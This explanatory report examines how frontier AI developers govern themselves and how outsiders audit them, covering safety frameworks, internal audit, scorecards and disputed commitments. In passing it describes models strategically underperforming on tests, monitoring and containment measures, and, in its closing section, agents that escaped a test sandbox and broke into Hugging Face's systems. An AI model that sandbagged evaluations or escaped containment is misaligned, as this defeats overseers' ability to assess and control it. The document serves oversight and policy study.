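# Self-governance and external audit of frontier AI developers

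## What it means to check an AI developer from inside or from outside

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. As of December 2026, the main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build models that are not far behind. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Legislators tend to use measurable quantities, mostly computing power and revenue. For instance, the Illinois safety law of July 2026 covers frontier companies with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety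 audits of AI models*).

These companies make claims about safety that matter to people who never use their products. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Biological weapons are the standard example. Developers commonly report that they tested a new model's ability to help someone make one before releasing it. The discussion below uses that claim as a running example because it involves almost every difficulty in checking a developer.

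### Why public information is not enough

Suppose a company releases a model with a system card, a report on the model's properties and risks. In it, the company says it ran the biological weapons test and found the risk acceptable. A careful reader would want to know which version of the model the company tested, how hard the testers tried, and what happened to any results that looked bad. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough information to judge whether its result applies to other uses and whether the company softened or withheld unwelcome findings.

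Repeating the test from outside does not work well either. The public product is trained and filtered to refuse dangerous requests, so an outsider who asks it about pathogens mostly learns how well it refuses. Whether the underlying model contains the dangerous knowledge matters most if a thief copies the model or a user gets around the filters. To measure that knowledge, a tester needs a version with most of the safeguards removed, which developers have obvious reasons not to release to the public.

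Some secrecy is legitimate. Developers already withhold details of how an attacker might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, since those details could help the attacker. A law that forced companies to publish everything would give outsiders the information they lack, but it would also release these details, which would be a worse problem than the secrecy.

Brundage and colleagues expect outsiders to learn less from public information over time. Companies may restrict dangerous models to internal use or to a few selected customers. When several models work together on a problem, the final answer reveals less about how the system reached it. A sufficiently capable model may also strategically score low on a test, and a grader who sees only the answers could mistake it for a weak model.

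All of this can happen at an honest company. Developers can be wrong about their own models, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. Developers also want to release their products. When a product needs only the safety team's sign-off to launch on schedule, the team comes under pressure to narrow the test or sign early.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release, have found safety issues that developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues reported in December 2025 that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their evaluations. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they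 have a stake in the demand for auditing, but they are also well placed to know what access evaluators get.

Better access would not solve every problem with outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Even an independent expert will get unreliable results from a poor test of biological risk.

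### The kinds of check, from nearest to farthest

Internal controls, the checks closest to the work, are procedures inside a company that prevent or detect breaches of its rules. For example, a release checklist prevents the company from releasing a model until the biosecurity team has filed its results. Under internal controls, the company's own testers and the manager who approves the release would check the biological weapons claim.

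Internal audit is a review of those controls by company staff who report to the board, not to the managers they review. An internal auditor would check the records to confirm that the biosecurity team ran the required test on the right version of the model before the release date, but would not normally test the model themselves.

Professional self-regulation governs individuals instead of companies. A profession sets its own entry requirements and conduct rules and disciplines its own members, as doctors and lawyers do. If AI engineering worked this way, a panel of fellow engineers could revoke the licence of an engineer who carelessly signed off the biological test. AI engineering has no compulsory licence, so engineers cannot currently be disciplined this way.

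In industry peer review, companies in the same business examine one another. Biosecurity staff from a rival developer would review the test or run their own version of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something similar, each assessing the safety of the other's systems.

Third-party evaluations and external audits are different checks, though news reports often use the terms interchangeably. A third-party evaluation is an outside body's test of a particular model or safeguard. In a biological test, specialists from an outside laboratory would question the model about pathogens and report how much it helped. An external audit is an outside body's check of a company's claims and practices against set criteria, using non-public information. An auditor might repeat part of the biological test, but would also read the logs, interview the staff who ran it and check whether the model tested matches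 the one on sale. The auditor would also judge whether the company had followed its safety framework, which is its published policy on dangerous capabilities.

The difference matters because a sound evaluation of one model can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer may run many variants at once, some for internal research and some for particular customers, with different safeguards on each. Testing only the flagship product leaves the others unexamined. The flagship can also change within days if the company loosens a filter or connects a new tool. No full audit by this definition existed at the end of 2025. The closest was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues place that review at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

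Certification adds a formal statement from an outside body that a company or product meets a standard. Underwriters Laboratories has long certified consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its mark because buyers look for it. A certifier would compare the developer's biological testing with a published standard and grant or refuse a certificate.

Government oversight, in which public officials use legal powers over the company, is the farthest outside. A regulator could demand the records of the biological test and penalise a false statement about it. A government body can also act as a third-party evaluator instead, as the UK AI Security Institute does when it tests a model with the developer's consent.

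### Four questions to ask of any check

Checks further from the company tend to be more independent, but distance is a poor guide to how strong they are. For any proposed check, it helps to ask who writes the standard, who does the checking, who pays, and who can stop a release.

A check can only be as demanding as the standard it applies. For example, someone has to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give. If the developer decides, even an honest outside auditor might confirm only that the developer met its own standard. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme case of a company whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could verify that claim without making the public any safer, so they want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own promises.

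Whoever checks a developer needs both skill and a reason to be honest. A rival's biologists have the skill, but they may gain from delaying a competitor, or may go easy on it hoping for the same treatment later. Government examiners have less at stake commercially, but most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models. An auditor that depends on a few large clients for its income has a reason to keep them happy, a problem that Brundage and colleagues illustrate with the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard.

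An evaluator can find a problem without having the power to stop a release. An evaluator who discovers that a model gives real help with a weapon can tell the developer, and can tell the public if the contract allows it, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

The usual answers look like this, though individual schemes vary.

| Kind of check | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who usually pays | Who can stop a release |
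|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Its testers and managers | The company | Management |
| Internal audit | The company and its board | Staff who report to the board | The company | The board, on the auditors' advice |
| Professional self-regulation | The profession | A panel of fellow members | Members, through fees | Nobody directly; a licensed member can refuse to sign |
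| Industry peer review | The companies jointly | Staff of other companies | The companies | Management of the reviewed company |
| Third-party evaluation | The evaluator, often in agreement with the company | The evaluator | The company, a donor or a government | Management |
| External audit | A law, an outside standard or the company's own policy | The auditor | The company | Management or the board, unless a law attaches consequences to the findings |
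| Certification | A standards body | The certifier | The company | The certifier, but only where a law or a buyer insists on the certificate |
| Government oversight | Legislators and agencies | Officials, or auditors they recognise | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The agency, if the law gives it that power |

Only a government can stop a release that the company is determined to make. The other checks work by informing the people in charge or by creating consequences for ignoring a bad result. For example, a customer may leave, an insurer may raise the premium, or an engineer may refuse to sign off.

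Most mature industries combine several kinds of checks because each has a different weak point. In American financial reporting, the company keeps its own controls, a private firm audits the accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation established by law in 2002, sets auditing standards and inspects the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar split for AI, with private auditors working under public supervision. They argue for this partly because they think governments will lag in expertise and speed, and partly because they would rather not give a single institution all the authority over AI. They also think private auditing without public oversight would deteriorate into an empty formality.

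Adding layers of checks does not help much if the answer to one of the four questions is the same for every layer. The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, has four layers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. On paper, several groups check the biological weapons test, but the companies themselves will meet to establish the standards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports no enforcement mechanism, so the decision to release stays with the company.

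### From promises in 2023 to an audit mandate in 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a voluntary promise to the White House to test their models before release, with outside experts taking part in some of the testing. California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Assembly analysis of the next attempt, SB 53, describes it as much narrower and focused on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists what developers must now give the state and the public: a published safety framework, a report with each new model, assessments of catastrophic risk and notice of critical incidents. New York passed a similar law. Illinois became the first state to require large developers to retain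 an independent auditor every year when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It is less clear who will carry out the audits, since a column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), points out that the profession the statute describes does not exist yet. By contrast, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the September accord as Washington formally settling on self-regulation.

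### Why ownership matters

Checks inside a company depend on authority that its leaders or owners can withdraw. A safety framework is a company policy, and the people who adopted it can amend it. Reporting to the board protects internal auditors from the managers they review, but a controlling owner, one with enough votes to choose the board, can replace directors who side with the auditors.

If the biological weapons test gives a worse result than the framework allows, management could hold the model back or rewrite the threshold. If the person who controls the company wants the model released, nobody inside is likely to resist for long. An owner who takes the danger seriously could use the same power to delay a model that impatient investors want released. In both cases the outcome depends on one person's judgement, which outsiders cannot inspect and which may change.

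Outside checks are harder to undo than inside ones, but how much harder varies. An owner cannot repeal a statute, but a company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a different one next year, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop whenever its owner prefers.

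## How developers govern themselves

Most of the steps between a worrying test result and a release happen inside the company, under its safety framework. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have similar parts but give the board different roles. The biological weapons test from the running example shows who decides what.

### A biological test at Anthropic

Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. It starts from capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs extra protection. The policy sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons whose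 effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people with the necessary skills.

Someone then has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic used to specify some of the tests in advance, but dropped this approach in 2024 because its best tests kept changing and a fixed list could miss new dangers. Staff now gather the evidence they consider relevant and argue from it. That is reasonable when the science is new, but it means no test score automatically forces the company to act.

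A model that crosses the lower threshold needs safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Trusted users can get exemptions. Testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses, and the company pays outsiders who find a way around them. Security controls make the model harder to steal.

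At the higher threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers should be able to argue that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or steal it. Meeting this standard would probably require the fourth level on a security scale devised by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

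Anthropic sets out its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. Company specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

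Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in choosing the company's directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. Almost any developer could make this argument about its own model, so it makes sense to require approval from people other than the two executives.

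Anthropic then publishes the report with some passages removed and discloses the removals. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a series of claims with supporting arguments, a list of limitations, and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of part of the assessment. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. A bad result on the biological test would not by itself require a review, but the Trust can ask for one even when these conditions are not met.

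### OpenAI's process and the Astra decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a High model gives someone with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering work itself if connected to laboratory equipment. High models need safeguards against misuse before release, and Critical models also need safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has specified the safeguards for Critical models, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

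OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The group judges how much risk remains, and OpenAI says it advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release.

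OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, for cybersecurity rather than biology. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI put its strictest security requirements on work with Astra and paused some training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also described the stronger safeguards it would require for release.

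The company found the danger, told the public and tightened its controls in under four weeks. It also decided for itself when Astra had reached the threshold and what safeguards a Critical model needed. The framework leaves a lot of room for such judgement. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that even for High models it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

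### Who can make exceptions and change the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI can both depart from their usual practice without a formal waiver. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer uses judgement to interpret the company's policy. If Anthropic's safeguards change after a Risk Report describes them, the company can proceed and account for the change in a later report. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so it could release a model with weaker safeguards than the group recommended. The company's board committee would then have to decide whether to object.

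Changing Anthropic's policy involves more people than applying it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and then amended it four times by July. Some amendments strengthened oversight. One gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But another narrowed access to the full report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework.

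The companies also write documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel among those who can propose updates to the framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law requires more than its own policy covers. A company may therefore be able to loosen a voluntary promise without changing what it tells regulators about its legal compliance.

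Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish frameworks too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework when it chose which dangers to track. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share features including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. METR also stresses that each policy takes its own approach. Two companies could both promise internal oversight, for instance, even if one requires a board vote and the other only a memo to the chief executive.

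### Safety cases and safeguards at each stage

OpenAI's framework applied most of its safeguards at release. This approach became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

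One proposed addition is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A checklist might record whether the team tested the barrier between a model and the internet. A safety case would start with the claim that the model cannot reach the internet, list the ways that claim could be wrong, and give evidence against each. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

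*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, says the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of cases where a model misbehaved. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

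OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment. While staff use it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by large numbers of customers. Models now train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

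OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Some of this monitoring dates from August, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

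### The three lines and internal audit

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines. Operating teams do the work and manage its everyday risks. Risk and compliance staff write internal rules, advise the operating teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check both groups. At an AI developer, biosecurity researchers might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a risk team might question whether they tested it hard enough, and an auditor might check that the risk team did so and that someone acted on its concerns.

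Dividing responsibilities only works if people do not have to check their own decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as a risk manager would, but also approves releases with the chief executive. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but the policy does not require the reviewers to report to the board.

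*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a more independent arrangement, in which a chief audit executive draws up an audit plan based on the company's largest risks and the board approves it. The auditors report directly to the board and work separately from the product and safety teams.

Their audits could cover three levels, which have different costs:

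- Model-level audits examine the model and its immediate safeguards, including whether the biological test measures real ability and whether the classifiers hold up under attack. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly.
- System-level audits look at the surrounding protections, such as access controls, logs and the response to incidents. Ordinary cybersecurity auditors already have many of the skills. They can find out whether the company would notice someone getting around a safeguard, but not how often people succeed.
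- Governance-level audits check whether the right people made a decision with the right information. They are the cheapest and their findings last longest. They can also give false comfort. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents, yet it failed to fix known vulnerabilities.

Auditors who work for the company can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but the public may feel that the company is auditing itself. The best-qualified candidates may also come from the teams they would have to audit, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture in which an employee runs the audit function and brings in specialists as needed. A company could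 also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Audits are harder to time for AI developers than for banks. Companies commonly audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They suggest keeping annual audits for governance and auditing the riskiest technical areas more often. After an incident, a quick review could give the board limited assurance in six to eight weeks.

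Auditors also need enough access to check what managers tell them. Staff interviews, test results and system logs help them check whether a decision followed the developer's policies and organisation chart. Greater access makes the audit more reliable but increases the risk of a leak. Developers could give different auditors different levels of access, or let them inspect the most sensitive files only in a secure room for a limited time.

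In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance as a whole, or their compliance with their own frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk processes and to report the results to the board. An internal auditor still cannot block a release, and Gomez and colleagues repeat Schuett's (2024) warning that real independence is difficult in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

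### The case for self-governance

A developer's own staff know things about a model that an outsider would need months to learn. They watched the training, know which tests failed for technical reasons, and can try the model before anyone has added safeguards. They may also be better at finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set the goal of building an internal system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company reported in October 2026 that it had succeeded, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it compared the system with outsiders who were paid when they found a way around the filters.

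Companies can also act faster than governments. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it, while the new audit duty in Illinois does not begin until 2028. A company can hold back a product without waiting for lawmakers to agree on what is dangerous. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

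Checking a model internally also limits how many people see dangerous information. A thorough review of the biological test requires seeing the questions, the model's best answers and the methods that got past its safeguards. Employees can study this material on systems the company already protects, while each outside reviewer adds another place it could leak from.

Perhaps the best argument for self-governance is that nobody yet knows what the right rules are. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this schedule led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If a legislature had written the three-month rule into law, developers might have had to keep running rushed tests for years.

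Good rules at one company can also spread to others, which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Company frameworks have also provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

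Amodei has an obvious interest in this account because it helps justify building frontier models at Anthropic. But in the same essay, Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can also push safety standards down, and proposes going beyond voluntary rules with legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development.

### The same executives write, interpret and waive the rules

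Self-governance is weakest when safety conflicts with something else the company's leaders want. Suppose the biological test gives an ambiguous result a week before a rival launches a competing model. The executives could decide that the model falls just short of the threshold, accept that it has crossed the threshold but judge a cheaper safeguard to be good enough, or propose a new threshold. They could do any of this without lying, just by resolving each uncertainty in the direction that suited them.

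At Anthropic, the board could refuse to change the threshold. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether the model had crossed it, and the board would normally hear about their decision only afterwards. At OpenAI, a board committee could look into the leadership's decision to reject safety advice, but it would depend heavily on information from inside the company. How firmly either board would resist also depends on who can replace its directors.

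Letting developers fix their own bad rules creates the same difficulty. Anthropic had good reasons to lengthen its testing interval, but it had also just missed the old deadline by three days. A company with worse reasons could make the same change and give the same explanation. Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, but they cannot easily tell whether the company's internal evidence supported the change.

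Promises that depend on competitors leave even more to the executives' judgement. Anthropic says that if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its executives would have to judge this with incomplete information about their rivals, and deciding that the lead had gone would free them to continue development.

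Anthropic's employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a board member. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Because at least 200 employees read the full Risk Report, executives would struggle to hide a bad test result. They could more easily acknowledge the result and argue that the benefits of release justify the risk, since the policy leaves that judgement to them.

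## Whether developers have kept their own rules

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check whether they kept them. Developers can fall short in different ways, though critics tend to call every disappointment a broken promise. Suppose a developer has promised to run a biological weapons test before each release. If it skips the test, it has broken the promise. If it announces beforehand that it will test only every second model, it has openly revised the promise, and people can object to the new rule without accusing the developer of a breach. If it promised only "appropriate" testing, outsiders could not show that it had broken the promise, whatever it did.

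A penalty might deter a company from skipping a test it had promised to run, but it would not help if the company is free to rewrite the promise, or if the promise is too vague for anyone to tell when the company has broken it.

### What the scorecards measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

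OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on this measure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence that they tested for all the dangers listed in the commitments, including biological weapons.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had acted on a commitment. The company may still have acted, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures. Some of the high marks are also misleading, because companies whose models make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. OpenAI's 83% therefore does not mean that it kept 83% of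 its promises. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the wording of the commitments, since nobody can say exactly what would satisfy a promise to advance privacy.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 resulting frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science cannot explain all of the shortfall.

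This study scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly despite running careful tests it never wrote down. The study is most useful as evidence that the frameworks are vague. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

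The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. Its December 2025 index covered eight companies, only five of which answered its survey. Fortune (2025) reported that few grades were above a C. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covered nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven experts read public documents and survey answers, then graded each company in six areas. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out exactly why Anthropic did better than OpenAI.

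The July index also shows how much a reviewer can miss without access to a company's internal records. Using evidence gathered up to 3 June, it ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the company's work with outside testers. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen AI agents reach the internet from the company's research systems without permission, but the public did not learn of this until August.

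### Broken promises and disputed ones

xAI provides the clearest example of a broken promise. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher's article draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog that records changes to companies' safety policies. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it can act on its own. The framework itself had also appeared six months after the deadline xAI had set for it.

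It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, which should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI argued that its framework was ambiguous and required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the argument before the release.

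In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, and its score on one reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said the earlier evaluations applied, then added that Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for a week. Google had not published its test results, so outsiders can't rule out that it ran every test it had promised.

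Google also revised its first cybersecurity threshold in September 2025, two months before a major release, Gemini 3 Pro. Under the February framework, a model crossed the threshold if it made serious attacks at least ten times cheaper. The September version instead set the threshold at whether the model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 older hacking challenges, compared with 6 for Google's earlier models, but none of 13 new and harder ones. Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that the model might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one, without having become any safer.

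Google said it wrote harder challenges because the old ones would soon be too easy. This is plausible, since a test on which a model scores almost perfectly cannot measure much further progress. But it does not explain why Google also changed the definition of the threshold. Google made the revision openly, so it did not break a promise, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the definition because the science had improved or because a launch was approaching.

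### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and it did not have the matching safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay only under narrower conditions, which include having a significant lead over its rivals.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on, so its staff had a reason to conclude that a model was below it. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led them to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments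 on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky makes a serious argument that if a bad result on the biological weapons test automatically stops the business, the people interpreting the test have a strong incentive to doubt the result. They may report it more honestly if the consequences are less drastic. But executives then have more freedom to decide how to respond, and they face the same commercial pressure.

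Gallagher cites a July 2024 article in which Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because their investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate the cost. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakening of pause pledges a "moving goalpost". They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges, and asked Anthropic to reverse its change.

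Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than Anthropic's written policy, which still requires an adequate risk assessment but leaves room for the marginal-risk argument.

Gallagher and Karnofsky largely agree that the cause was a rule that bound only one company in a race. Gallagher concludes that somebody other than the developers should write minimum standards for all of them. Gallagher thinks an auditor would not be enough, because Anthropic had already put its duties under California law into a separate, thinner document. Anthropic would probably pass an audit against that document, since it contains few firm commitments.

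Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause rather than secretly breaking it. But such a promise is only useful if the developer keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it because of the expense.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools and work without step-by-step instructions, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents escaped that environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

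OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives most of the dates below.

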